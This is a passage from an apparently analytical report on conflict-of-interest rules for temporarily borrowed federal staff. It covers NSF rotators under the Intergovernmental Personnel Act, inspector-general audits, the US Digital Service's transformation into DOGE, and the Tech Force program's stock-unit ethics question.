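More recently, many politicians have complained instead that the NRC is too slow and cautious. In 2024 Congress told the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy, which restored a little of the old duty to promote it. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months. The next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given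 no cause.

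## Can ethics rules contain divided loyalty? Intergovernmental Personnel Act details

The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote the industry it regulated, so better ethics rules would have done little for it. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has a simpler problem. Many of the people who help it choose which research to fund are professors on loan from universities that compete for the grants. The NSF relies mainly on ethics rules to deal with this. Its inspector general has repeatedly audited its use of borrowed staff since 2010, so it is a good place to see what such rules can do.

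### Who can lend staff, and on what terms

Congress passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act mainly to help state and local governments by letting them trade staff with federal agencies. According to GAO's *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989), however, agencies had used it since 1975 mostly to bring in people from colleges and universities. GAO's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* (1989) counted 3,996 agreements by 36 agencies over five fiscal years. Record-keeping has been patchy. Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022) reports that the Defense Department knew of 64 participants in fiscal 2020 but could not tell whether some of its components had any.

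The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) allows state, local and tribal governments, accredited colleges and universities, and federally funded research centers to lend staff. A nonprofit also qualifies if one of its main functions is to provide services such as research or advice to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Ordinary companies do not qualify, because Congress wrote the law to help public bodies cooperate.

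Companies can still have close ties to organizations eligible to lend staff. For example, a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia National Laboratories, a federally funded research center. Nonprofits may also take money from companies or rich individuals. The agency that wants to borrow an employee decides whether the nonprofit qualifies, and other agencies can rely on that decision indefinitely, according to the Office of Personnel Management's guidance page, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*.

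An employee can go on loan after 90 days in a career job with the lending employer. The loan can last up to four continuous years, after which the employee must return to that employer for at least twelve months before another assignment. The assignment ends automatically if the employee leaves the lending employer. The law therefore requires employees to keep the tie to their employer that Truman wanted the dollar-a-year men to cut.

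The agency and the lending organization negotiate who pays the salary, and the agency may cover all, some or none of it. Under the U.S. Code, a person on detail counts as a federal employee for the main conflict-of-interest laws, including the recusal rule and the ban on outside pay, but under the Act the lending organization is expected to keep paying her. This arrangement would not protect a donor who paid her directly.

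When the assignment ends, the detailee returns to her employer. OPM advises agencies to state in the agreement that she can return to her old job or a comparable one, and it tells them not to offer detailees permanent posts. These terms protect detailees' careers and stop agencies from hiring them away from their employers.

### Professors who help choose the grants

Between fiscal 2008 and 2017, people on IPA details accounted for about 12 percent of the NSF's workforce and 17 percent of its staff costs, according to a 2018 GAO review. Their number ranged from 162 to 190. In 2016 they held 139 of the 506 program director posts. Program directors choose outside reviewers and recommend which proposals to fund. Another 39 program directors were visiting scientists on the federal payroll under a separate NSF program.

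IPA detailees were even more common near the top. In November 2017 they held 29 of the 88 executive posts in the seven scientific directorates, the foundation's main departments, and headed six of the seven. No other agency seems to borrow its leaders on this scale. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NSF's Workforce Management* (2010) looked at five other agencies that borrow scientists, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. Detailees made up 1 percent or less of the staff at each, and only the NSF routinely used them as executives.

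These detailees were expensive because the NSF matched their university salaries, which have no federal ceiling. In fiscal 2017, 63 of the 162 earned more than the $187,000 maximum for senior federal executives, and one earned about $311,000. The inspector general, Allison Lerner, told Congress in *Statement of Allison C. Lerner* (2015) that each detailee had cost on average over $36,000 a year more than a permanent employee, or about $6.7 million in all. Besides salaries, this included a living allowance in Washington for most of them and reimbursement to some for consulting fees they had given up.

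In fiscal 2017, the National Science Foundation began requiring universities to pay at least 10 percent of a new detailee's salary and benefits unless it granted a waiver. It also stopped replacing detailees' consulting income. It decided against a salary cap because it feared losing recruits, especially in computer science and engineering.

### No performance reviews for borrowed executives

The 2010 audit began because a Senate committee worried that rotating executives left gaps in management. IPA detailees held 20 of 75 senior science posts. The auditors found no sign that personnel management was failing overall, but the NSF did not include detailees in its formal performance system. A detailee serving as division director had no written record of performance, although the NSF reviewed permanent directors every year.

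The NSF agreed to fix this and began asking for performance plans in 2011. Lerner testified in 2015 that the agency had received 107 appraisals of program-level detailees for the latest cycle but only ten for executives, although it had 24 executive performance plans on file. A written review might show that an executive handled conflicts of interest carelessly, but only if her supervisor had noticed.

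### One rotator's letter of support

The most detailed evidence on divided loyalty concerns one program officer. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015) describes her year at the foundation without naming her. Before she arrived in March 2012, her supervisor at her home institution worried that the loan might stop the institution from winning NSF money. The foundation's ethics official explained on a conference call that the institution could still apply, as long as the program officer did not review its proposals.

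She had often written letters supporting other people's proposals, and it was harder to settle what she should do when one of those proposals came to the NSF. The conflicts official in her division says he asked her for a list and never got it. She says she never got a written answer from him, and that she and her supervisor agreed to pass such proposals to colleagues. She later handled several of them anyway. One contained a letter she had signed, and she had recently worked with both scientists requesting the money.

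The ethics training and financial disclosure that should have caught this were both late. She put off the ethics course until the last day of the year, when she took an online version meant for experienced staff. Her financial disclosure was due in April 2012. She submitted a blank form after almost a year of reminders, and a completed one only later. She told investigators that she had been clearing a backlog of proposals and had not thought the form would reveal anything relevant.

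The NSF did not renew the rotator's agreement, and she went home in March 2013. The ethics official had asked for another division to re-examine the awards, but managers put her supervisor in charge of the review, although he had openly defended her. The reviewer he chose told him that the proposal itself gave little justification for the award and raised a concern about bias. The supervisor told his managers that the reviewer had found no bias. He also lied to the investigators, and retired after the NSF proposed to fire him.

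Managers then arranged a second review and hid the conflict from the reviewer to avoid influencing her. She noticed that the award had gone ahead with one favorable review and two unfavorable ones. When investigators told her about the rotator's ties, she said she would not have made the award.

The rotator who appeared to have shown favoritism said she had never read the proposal. Her predecessor, also a rotator, had negotiated the budget and promised the money before he left, and he expected her to honor the promise. A third program officer had written the justification under her name, as he had done for other rotators for years. So the official record named a person with a conflict who had made no real decision, and left out two people whose conflicts nobody had checked. Recusal can't work if the agency's records don't show who decided.

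About a month after she left, someone, probably inside the foundation, created a second NSF identification number for her. Her first number carried a warning, which the new one lacked, that she was in her *cooling-off year*. During that year, former staff may not discuss proposals with the NSF and must act through a *substitute negotiator*, a colleague who speaks for them. Her institution applied for $14 million for a project she would lead and named a substitute negotiator, but she discussed the proposal with NSF staff herself. The official managing the proposal knew about the cooling-off year and talked to her anyway.

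The inspector general's office warned that it had studied one rotator in one division and did not know how common such problems were. A House committee held a hearing within days. In January 2017 Congress ordered the NSF to improve how it documented and managed temporary staff's conflicts of interest, and to justify each year any rotator salary above the senior executive maximum (U.S. Code, *Personnel oversight*, 2021).

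### Warnings that staff could click past

Five months later, the NSF Office of Inspector General's *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017) covered the whole agency and found that most detailees had followed most of the procedures.

| Safeguard | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Conflict warning attached to the person's record | Missing for only one current detailee |
| Ethics course within 90 days | 59 of the 76 program officers whose dates they could check |
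| Financial disclosure on time, 2015 | 176 of 233 |
| Financial disclosure on time, 2016 | 183 of 194 |
| Signed exit form on file | 19 of 25 |
| Substitute negotiator named for awards in the cooling-off year | 9 of 11 |

But the warning was only a banner on the screen. The auditors asked three detailees to open the file of an award they had once held and the file of an award to their home institution. All three were visibly uncomfortable, but each could click past the banner. One, a division director whose division had funded her research, could open the confidential reviews of her own proposal. The system would also have let a program officer with a conflict of interest recommend funding.

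The NSF's lawyers said staff had a personal duty to remember their conflicts, and that the software could not capture every kind of conflict. Management judged the risk of detailees opening their own proposals too low to justify the cost of a technical block. The auditors answered that the NSF could at least ensure it never assigned a file to someone with a conflict, which would not require new software. The auditors' argument seems stronger, since the 2015 case centered on an assignment that should never have been made.

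Detailees were not supposed to apply for new grants while at the NSF. Three did so in 2014, and two won. One received $783,506 on the day their detail ended. The foundation's lawyers regarded two of the three proposals as continuations of earlier work, which the rules permit, although neither proposal mentioned any earlier work. The rule is hard to enforce if applicants can decide for themselves whether that exception applies.

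The NSF agreed to the auditors' other recommendations, but it had been slow to act on earlier ones. After the 2015 case, its conflicts officials had favored locking staff out of the grants system until they filed their disclosures, but the auditors found no sign that the NSF had acted on the idea. It had, however, cut the number of people who could create identification numbers from more than 1,600 to 119.

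### An unpaid post and a $250,000 salary

Later audits examined whether the people on loan had a real employer. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NSF's Vetting Process* (2023) reviewed 25 of the 150 agreements that began in 2018 and 2019. One was for a senior executive who worked for a scientific institution that had never applied to join the program. A second institution, already in the program, gave the executive an unpaid research position with the same start and end dates as the NSF assignment.

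Since there was no salary to match, the NSF director's office negotiated one of $250,000, about a third above the ceiling for federal executives. The executive and a senior official of the second institution then falsely reported that the institution had been paying this salary. The inspector general referred the matter to federal prosecutors, who declined the case. The first institution could have qualified as a lender if it had applied, so the loan might have been lawful with the right paperwork, though at a lower salary. The NSF had taken the second institution's word about the job, and a nominal job was enough to get around the rule on who may lend staff.

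The same audit found a detailee who served for almost two years before the NSF ended the assignment over concerns that included foreign contacts and interests. The post did not need a security clearance, and the NSF's checks for such posts did not cover foreign influence. The NSF accepted all five of the auditors' recommendations, which included checking salaries and job histories with the detailee's home institution.

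### Who supervises the permanent staff

In 2022 the Office of Personnel Management clarified that a detailee may lead a project and assign work but may not rate, reward or discipline federal staff. The most recent review, the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025), found that 27 IPA detailees were still supervisors in October 2024. They directly supervised 197 of the foundation's 2,002 staff, and another 827 worked further down their chains of command.

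Whether detailees can supervise staff matters for conflicts of interest because recusal usually means handing the file to a colleague. If a division director on loan from a university steps aside from its proposal, the decision may go to a deputy whose bonus and rating depend on her. The deputy can know what she would like without being told. A ban on supervision by detailees weakens that pressure, although the director might still set priorities and budgets.

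The personnel office told the NSF directly in September 2024 that detailees could not hold supervisory posts. Over the next three months, the foundation advertised two more supervisory jobs to detailees. It agreed with the inspector general's findings but said the change was complicated because it would need permanent executive positions for the work and had to amend existing agreements. In May 2025 it announced a reorganization that would abolish its divisions and keep far fewer rotators, so the 2024 figures may show the arrangement at its peak.

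### What the foundation gained

The NSF argues that rotators know where their fields are heading and that other scientists trust them. The few staff GAO interviewed in 2018 said much the same. Executives liked the common practice of pairing a borrowed director with a permanent deputy, because the director knew the science and the deputy knew the agency. The drawbacks of using rotators were constant turnover and a hard first year. One permanent employee thought that only other rotators replaced departing ones, although 32 of the 88 executives had previously held staff-level jobs at the foundation. GAO concluded that the NSF had never fully evaluated what rotators contributed.

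The foundation responded with a study by its own evaluation office. *Rotator Study* (Freyman, 2022) showed that detailees were coming from a wider range of states and institutions. The number of states that sent none fell from 11 in fiscal 2016 to 6 in 2020, and the share of detailees from institutions outside the research-intensive group rose from 15.7 to 20.4 percent. By fiscal 2019, detailees also cost less in salary and benefits than comparable federal staff. Their full cost may still have been higher, because that comparison leaves out living allowances, which cost $3.1 million in fiscal 2017.

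None of this measures the quality of the decisions. A professor from a small college in a state that had previously sent no one may broaden the foundation's contacts, but the study doesn't show whether she picks better research than a permanent program officer would.

### When a donor pays the lender

The conflict laws address the detailee's ties to an employer, but someone else may fund that employer. In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salaries of two people working in the White House science office. More than a dozen of the office's roughly 140 staff had some connection with Schmidt, and its general counsel had raised concerns about those connections. Schmidt had invested in artificial intelligence while the office worked on AI policy. Schmidt Futures replied that it was one of several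 funders and that the office had been short of money for years. The White House said the office had followed the ethics rules.

In December of that year, Politico reported that Schmidt's money had also helped the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, place more than two dozen people in the administration. The federation responded that he was only one of its donors.

A similar dispute followed in October 2023 over the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays fellows with knowledge of AI and other technologies to work in federal agencies and congressional offices. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy, gives away money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and had earlier made a large grant to OpenAI. Critics told Politico that the network behind the fellowship steered Washington toward distant catastrophic risks and toward licensing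 rules that would suit the leading AI companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the fellowship existed to promote particular policies.

The recusal rule does little in either case. It attributes the nonprofit's financial interests to the detailee, but generally not those of the donor behind it. A fellow could work on a regulation that raised the value of the donor's shares without violating the recusal rule, unless she or the nonprofit also stood to gain. The criminal provision does not cover congressional staff, so fellows on Capitol Hill are subject to House or Senate ethics rules instead.

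Donors can also have influence without giving instructions. If a foundation pays for ten specialists who worry about one danger and nobody pays for those who worry about another, agencies will hear more about the first, even if every specialist is honest. The defense of this arrangement is that an office that can't afford its own experts will otherwise learn about AI from company lobbyists. Agencies could keep the help and reduce the problem by publishing who ultimately pays each detailee and by drawing on several funders with different interests.

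### When companies could lend

In January 1969, President Lyndon Johnson created a separate program that did admit company staff. It became known as the executive exchange and ran for about two decades. Company managers spent about a year in a federal agency and then returned to their companies, while some federal managers went to work at companies.

In 1973 and 1974 an employee of Phillips Petroleum served on the exchange at the Federal Energy Office, which controlled oil prices and divided up scarce supplies during the Arab oil embargo. Members of Congress objected that a man due to return to an oil company should not work on the rules for oil companies. The office did need people who understood refining, and few of them worked outside the oil industry.

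The case shows why recusal works better at the NSF than at a regulator. A rotator from one university can step aside from that university's proposals and still handle hundreds of others. At the energy office, nearly every important decision about prices or supplies affected Phillips. If its employee had stepped aside from all of them, he would have had little left to do. Stepping aside only from matters that concerned Phillips alone would have left the same gap as Nelson's rule for the dollar-a-year men. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act avoids this problem by not letting corporations lend employees, but agencies then have to find their industry knowledge elsewhere.

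### Which rules worked

As far as the NSF's files show, recusal has the best track record there. In 2017 auditors searched the whole awards database for program officers who had recommended funding for their home institutions and reported finding none. The 2015 investigation gives reason for caution, because such a search relies on the officer named in the file. Recusal also doesn't prevent favoritism by colleagues, who know whose university has applied and may want a favor themselves the next year.

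The substitute negotiator rule worked poorly. It depended on a warning that a second identification number could remove, and the official who knew about the restriction ignored it. The rule has some value, because it keeps a former rotator from negotiating a budget with her friends at the agency. But even if everyone obeys it, the NSF's staff still know whose proposal the substitute is presenting.

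The figures for 2015 and 2016 suggest that disclosure improved once somebody was checking. But a form filed after someone has begun handling proposals is of little use, and the NSF never tied access to its grants system to filing on time. It also never tried a real access block, which, unlike the other safeguards, would not depend on busy scientists remembering their conflicts.

All these audits measured whether people followed procedures. None tested whether rotators' universities won more money than they should have, and the NSF could find out from its own files. In fiscal 2014 it received about 48,100 proposals and funded about 11,000, or 23 percent. Suppose that a rotator's presence raises her university's success rate in her division to 27 percent. If p is the success rate and n the number of proposals, chance alone makes the observed rate vary with a standard error of

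√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 0.23, a sample of about 440 proposals gives a standard error of two percentage points, half the supposed effect. If each rotator's university sent ten proposals a year to her division, the universities of 44 rotators would supply that many in one year. The foundation had 139 IPA program directors in 2016.

A higher success rate for a rotator's university would not prove favoritism, since the NSF recruits from strong universities and a professor may come home with a better idea of what makes a good proposal. Researchers would need to compare proposals with similar reviewer scores before, during and after the loan, then follow the funded projects. If the extra awards led to work as good as the rest, the rotator's knowledge probably helped, but if the work was worse, her university probably got favorable treatment. Economists have done something similar for medical research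 grants, but the NSF has published no such test of its rotators.

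## Do insiders answer to industry or to the White House? The US Digital Service

Unlike the NSF's rotators, most engineers at the US Digital Service had no job to return to, and seldom made decisions that affected their old companies. Yet in 2025 a new president changed the unit's purpose within weeks of taking office.

### From rescue team to permanent unit

In October 2013 the government opened HealthCare.gov, the website where people could buy insurance under President Barack Obama's health care law. It failed at once, and many visitors could not create an account. Private contractors had built the site, and GAO later criticized how the officials who hired them had planned and overseen the work. The White House brought in a small group of engineers from private companies, who helped fix the site.

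Other government software projects had gone just as badly. In *Digital Service Programs*, Powner (2016) gave a House committee GAO's list of earlier failures. The Office of Personnel Management had canceled its third attempt to automate retirement claims after spending about $231 million. The Department of Veterans Affairs had dropped a scheduling system after spending $127 million on it over nine years.

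In August 2014 the administration made the HealthCare.gov rescue team permanent as the US Digital Service. It placed the unit inside the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that prepares the president's budget and supervises how agencies are run. Mikey Dickerson, a former Google engineer who had worked on the rescue, became its first administrator.

The unit had about 98 staff by November 2015. Of these, 52 were hired under Schedule A, which lets agencies skip the usual competitive examination, for terms of up to two years that could be renewed for two more. Another 39 were consultants who worked for the unit intermittently. Dickerson avoided permanent appointments because he wanted new people to keep bringing in new ideas.

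The Digital Service sent small teams of engineers, designers and purchasing specialists to work beside an agency's own staff and contractors. When the agency could manage alone, the team moved to another project. The teams could influence what an agency bought, but they could not license, inspect or fine a company. 18F, a sister unit at the General Services Administration, built a hosting service for agencies on Amazon's servers. Both units recruited from Amazon, but Amazon already dominated cloud hosting, so a buyer with no ties to the company might easily have made the same choice.

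### What the engineers added

According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Impact Report 2024* (2024), 230 people were serving in the unit that August, the most in its history. In fiscal 2023 it received more than 100 requests for help and worked on 49 projects.

The US Digital Service's work on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, shows what such a team can do. After the COVID-19 emergency ended in 2023, states had to recheck whether everyone enrolled still qualified. The law required them to renew people automatically if existing government data showed they were eligible. Some states renewed more than half of their cases this way, while others renewed less than 10 percent.

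A Digital Service team worked in Michigan with state employees and contractors to trace how cases moved through the software. The changes they made more than doubled the number of automatic renewals, and the team then helped ten other states. The engineers and federal Medicaid officials also found a software error in 29 states that had wrongly cancelled coverage for about 400,000 children and family members. Their coverage was then restored.

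The unit could also work quickly. Early in the pandemic, it built software in six weeks for testing sites to report COVID-19 results. It later helped build the website for ordering free tests, which received more than 58 million orders in its first 48 hours.

The U.S. Digital Service's figures on its own results don't always agree. In its 2024 report, the unit said that customer satisfaction with the Social Security Administration's website rose 53 percent in the nine months after a redesign. In its tenth-anniversary account, it put the increase at 15 percent. Different surveys or dates could explain the gap. The unit also claimed credit for an increase from 10 million to 23 million households getting help with their internet bills. But the government had not yet begun its outreach campaign when the engineers arrived, so many of the new households would probably have joined anyway.

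After the 2025 changes, Dickerson told Nextgov/FCW that without the unit the government would rely more on contractors while losing the ability to "hold them accountable for results" (*21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE*, 2025). The Medicaid work supports his claim, because the engineers found faults in software that the states had paid for and were using. The Social Security Administration told GAO that it had saved money after a Digital Service team reviewed the quality of its new system for disability cases. Since 2016 the unit had trained more than 900 government purchasing staff to buy software.

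This was the closest the Digital Service came to overseeing companies, and it fits the argument that an agency needs insiders to check what companies tell it. But a government that has bought software can inspect it, run it and withhold payment, while a safety inspector often has to rely on the company's own data.

### Complaints from auditors and contractors

GAO's 2016 review covered 13 Digital Service projects at 11 agencies. Nine of the 13 project managers answered its question about satisfaction, and all nine were satisfied, with an average score of 4.67 out of 5. Among managers who had worked with 18F, which charged agencies for its services, 23 were satisfied and three were not.

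GAO was more critical of how the Digital Service measured its results. The unit had set itself four goals for the end of 2017:

- place more than 200 technical experts in agencies
- measurably improve five to eight of the government's most important services
- begin work on a software platform that several agencies could share
- attract more and better technology companies to government work, and train better buyers

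The US Digital Service had a numerical measure only for its hiring goal, and it had 152 people by May 2016. Dickerson cited the roughly one million visitors to a new college-comparison website in its first days as a sign of progress on services. That shows public interest, but not whether anyone chose a better college. Congress had also asked the unit for quarterly reports on the government's ten most important technology projects. The unit had worked on six of them but had not yet submitted a report.

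The auditors also worried that the engineers were bypassing chief information officers, the officials legally responsible for an agency's technology. Congress had strengthened these officers' role in budgets and contracts in 2014, yet the Digital Service wanted each agency's digital team to report directly to the agency's head or deputy. Of the four departments GAO examined, only Homeland Security had put the information officer's role in writing. The State Department's officer said he had not been much involved with his department's team.

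At a House hearing that June, according to Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama’s Tech Teams* (2016), Representative Will Hurd objected to teams that might "parachute" in, fix a problem and leave without the support of the agency's information officer. Dickerson answered that he always talked to that officer before starting a project, though some officers took more interest than others. Despite his criticisms, Powner said GAO had always supported having an emergency team at the White House.

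Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, asked why the government needed the two units at all, and how they avoided competing with private firms. Another member raised contractors' complaints that 18F built software itself when it could have bought it. Phaedra Chrousos, who headed the service that included 18F, replied that it looked first for something to buy.

A captured unit would more likely have pleased the companies it dealt with. But most of these contractors were not the engineers' former employers, so their complaints don't show how the engineers would have treated Google or Amazon.

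### January 2025

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump issued an order renaming the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service. He took it out of the Office of Management and Budget and made its administrator report to the White House chief of staff. He also created a temporary organization inside it, which was to last until July 4, 2026. DOGE, short for the Department of Government Efficiency, was a cost-cutting effort rather than a legal department. Trump said it was led by Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX.

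The Digital Service's staff soon had to attend interviews about their work. In *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse* (Slodysko and Tau, 2025), employees said that some interviewers wore visitors' badges, would not give their names, asked about political loyalty, and seemed to know little about technology. At a meeting the next week, according to Goldman (2025), employees heard that "the agency you joined no longer exists."

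In February the administration dismissed about 40 people. Nearly all were designers, product managers or people who worked on hiring and contracts. The only engineer dismissed was Jonathan Kamens, who believed he had lost his job for endorsing Kamala Harris on his personal blog and criticizing Musk to colleagues. About 65 of the original staff remained, and 21 of them resigned together on February 25.

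The 21 had all held senior jobs at technology companies such as Google and Amazon. They wrote that they had sworn to serve the public under any president, and that they would not use their skills to "compromise core government systems" or "dismantle critical public services". They also objected to DOGE's handling of sensitive data and to the dismissal of technical experts whose work DOGE claimed to value.

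Their careers may have made it easier to leave, since experienced engineers could expect to find other work. An official who doesn't need the job can refuse an order, an advantage of borrowed experts that writers on capture seldom mention. But the government lost these engineers' skills, and their refusal did not stop the work they objected to.

The administration described the changes as the president's right. Harrison Fields, a White House spokesman, said that "leftover career bureaucrats" who did not align with Trump or DOGE were not welcome in its mission. Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, said Trump would keep his promise to make the government more efficient and more accountable to taxpayers.

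The U.S. DOGE Service's website still describes much of the unit's old job. According to its *How we work* page, staff serve tours of no more than four years and advise agencies on buying technology. The unit's projects include Medicare and Medicaid systems, veterans' services and the federal student aid application form, now with more emphasis on "waste, fraud, and abuse". So some of the old work continued, but with far fewer of the original staff.

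| When | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 230 | People serving at the Digital Service |
| February 2025, after the dismissals | About 65 | Original staff still in the unit |
| February 25, 2025, after the resignations | About 44 | Original staff still in the unit |
| Fiscal 2025 | 49 | Full-time equivalents, based on hours worked over the year |
| January 16, 2026 | 20 | Those still in post out of 127 digital experts and consultants employed since January 20, 2025 |

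Each source counted differently, so the table shows a steep decline but not its exact size. If 230 people had worked full time from October 2024 to January 20, 2025, their hours alone would have come to about 70 full-time equivalents for the fiscal year. The president's budget figure of 49 therefore probably leaves out some people.

### What GAO could and could not find out

Members of Congress asked GAO who worked for DOGE and whether they had followed the ethics rules. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published in August, identified 206 people who had held posts in the Executive Office of the President between January 20, 2025 and January 31, 2026. That office includes the White House staff and the US DOGE Service. At least 128 of the 206 had left those posts by the end of that period.

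GAO's count of 206 "DOGE personnel" includes everyone the unit employed after Trump's order, both engineers from the old Digital Service and the people who replaced them. It leaves out DOGE staff who worked only at other agencies. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many people Musk brought into government.

Administration officials described four of the 206 as leaders: Musk; Amy Gleason, the unit's acting administrator; Russell Vought, the budget director; and Steve Davis, a longtime Musk executive who advised across the unit. The US DOGE Service had 165 of the 206: 145 employees, 16 people on loan from other agencies, three volunteers and one person whose status GAO could not establish. Eleven held posts in the White House Office, and four of those also held posts in the US DOGE Service. GAO could not tell where in the Executive Office another 33 had worked.

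At least 27, including Musk, were special government employees, who may serve up to 130 days a year and often keep outside jobs. For more than 150 others, GAO could not find out whether they had the same status.

Nine agencies gave GAO ethics information on 64 people who had worked both there and in the Executive Office.

| Step | Completed, out of 64 | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics training | 49 | 41 within the required 90 days |
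| Training in keeping records | 18 | 12 within the recommended 60 days |
| Financial disclosure | 38 | 31 filed within the usual 30 days |

Not all of the remaining people broke a rule. Some were on loan, and their home agencies were supposed to train them and collect their forms. Two employees at the General Services Administration left before their disclosures were due. The Defense Department did not train its special government employees in record-keeping at the time. But in four cases nobody certified a financial disclosure, so no official had completed the check for conflicts of interest.

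The information GAO could not get matters more than these totals. The Executive Office said its DOGE staff received the same ethics training as everyone else there, but it gave GAO no training records or financial disclosures and did not respond to requests for interviews. As of late July 2026, ten agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had not supplied what GAO asked for. GAO sent letters to Musk at Tesla's headquarters and to a Tesla adviser in Washington. Someone signed for both, but GAO received no reply.

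Officials at the Office of Government Ethics told GAO they were unsure who was running the ethics program for DOGE staff in the Executive Office. They had not reviewed any ethics program there since 2023, and said that several earlier administrations had also declined such reviews. They had no plans to review the US DOGE Service in the next four years because its temporary organization had ended, but GAO pointed out that the US DOGE Service itself still existed.

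The administration also treats the unit's documents as presidential records, which the public generally cannot request until five years after a president leaves office. Agency records can be requested at any time. Civil society groups have sued, arguing that the rules for agency records apply.

The NSF's inspector general could trace a single letter of support through the agency's files, but the Executive Office of the President has no inspector general, and GAO could not complete a list of who had worked there.

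### Musk's companies and their regulators

The old Digital Service repaired websites, but DOGE staff also helped cut agency workforces, review contracts and choose regulations to repeal. Musk's companies hold large federal contracts and answer to many federal regulators, so critics in Congress and the unions asked whether people tied to Musk were helping to make decisions that affected those companies.

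The US DOGE Service sent staff to several agencies of that kind. GAO found that the service had lent eight employees, each to one or more of eight agencies. Those agencies included the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates pollution from cars and rockets; the Department of Labor, which enforces factory safety rules; and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which could oversee the payment service that Musk planned for X. GAO did not name the employees or their former employers, or investigate whether any of the employees had influenced a decision about a Musk company.

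The White House responded that the conflict-of-interest law covered Musk and that he would step aside if a conflict arose. Gleason said that agencies could refuse the people her unit offered them. In March and April 2025 the Office of Government Ethics asked the White House what it had done about the questions from Congress. The White House's ethics official replied that it had improved its processes, and the office considered the matter closed.

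Recusal could not settle the dispute. As with the Phillips Petroleum employee at the energy office, Musk had interests in so many fields that a strict recusal rule would have ruled out much of the job. Outsiders also could not check whether Musk had stepped aside from anything, so the public record does not show whether DOGE staff favored Musk's companies. Musk left the White House post in May 2025.

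### Tech Force

In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) started the US Tech Force, a program to bring early-career technologists into agencies for about two years. The administration had pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government that year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

OPM wanted 1,000 people in the first group. LawAI's *US Tech Force* compares this with the Biden administration's drive to recruit AI specialists, which hired about 250 people in a year. Only ten people were at work in May 2026, but about 500 had started by mid-November, as FedScoop reported in *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, OPM's director, said the program was going "really well". Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approvals for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that the legal preference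 for veterans had made hiring difficult. Officials temporarily put him on administrative leave over the post.

Most recruits join as ordinary federal employees on limited terms, much as the Digital Service's did. But the program also takes engineering managers from partner companies, who go on unpaid leave to work full time for the government for one or two years and can then return to their companies. OPM announced 29 partners at the start, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and xAI. OPM says companies that joined later agreed to nominate employees for government service and to help people who finish the program find private jobs.

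The managers do not have to sell their shares, Nextgov/FCW reported in *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). Many technology companies pay staff partly in *restricted stock units*, shares that employees receive in stages, usually on condition of staying with the company. A manager on leave might still be due several years' worth. OPM feared that receiving them during government service would break section 209, which bars outside pay for a federal job. It called this an "existential challenge" for the program because nearly everyone it wanted to recruit had such stock units.

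In March 2026 the Justice Department cleared Tech Force staff to keep their unvested units while on leave. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026) reasoned that employees had already earned the units by working for the company, so the company was not paying them for their government work. Ethics experts and public sector lawyers told Nextgov/FCW that they were skeptical.

A manager with $300,000 in stock units that vest evenly over a two-year leave would receive $150,000 a year in stock from her company, on top of her federal salary. The number of shares would not depend on what she did in government, which supports the Justice Department's view. But the shares would be worth more if the company did well, so she would still have a reason to want decisions that helped it.

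Section 208 should keep a Tech Force manager out of matters that affect her company, because she still works for it and owns its stock. She might rarely have to step aside at an agency repairing its own payroll software, but often at one that buys cloud services or writes rules for technology companies. Tech Force managers therefore resemble the dollar-a-year men more than the Digital Service's engineers did, although the government pays the managers' salaries.

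### What a statute could have protected

The public record shows no case of a former employer steering the Digital Service's engineers. The unit was vulnerable mainly because the president controlled it, and independence from industry did not protect it from him. Obama's administration created it without an act of Congress. Gleason told a court in 2025 that it had "no independent statutory basis", meaning that its structure and powers came from Trump's order. Trump could therefore rename it, move it and give it new work in a single day.

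The Digital Service's short terms, which kept bringing in new people, also made its staff easy to remove. Federal employees on temporary appointments of two years or less generally cannot appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears such appeals from most permanent staff.

Congress could have written the unit's purpose into law and limited its budget to that purpose. Trump could still have set up a cost-cutting office, but would have had a harder time turning the Digital Service into one. Congress could also have given staff a right to appeal dismissal during their terms, which would have helped anyone fired over politics. An inspector general with a legal right to the unit's files might have found out what GAO could not, though Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

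Protecting the unit's director would have been harder, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A law also doesn't guarantee that an agency will survive. Congress recognized the US Agency for International Development by statute in 1998, and the Trump administration dismantled most of it in 2025.

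Moving the Digital Service out of the White House would also have made it less useful. Slodysko and Tau say it had influence across the government largely because it acted on the president's behalf. Chief information officers at other agencies already resented outsiders working on their systems. Without the White House behind them, the engineers might have had trouble getting access to fix anything.

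## What career records show about regulators and industry

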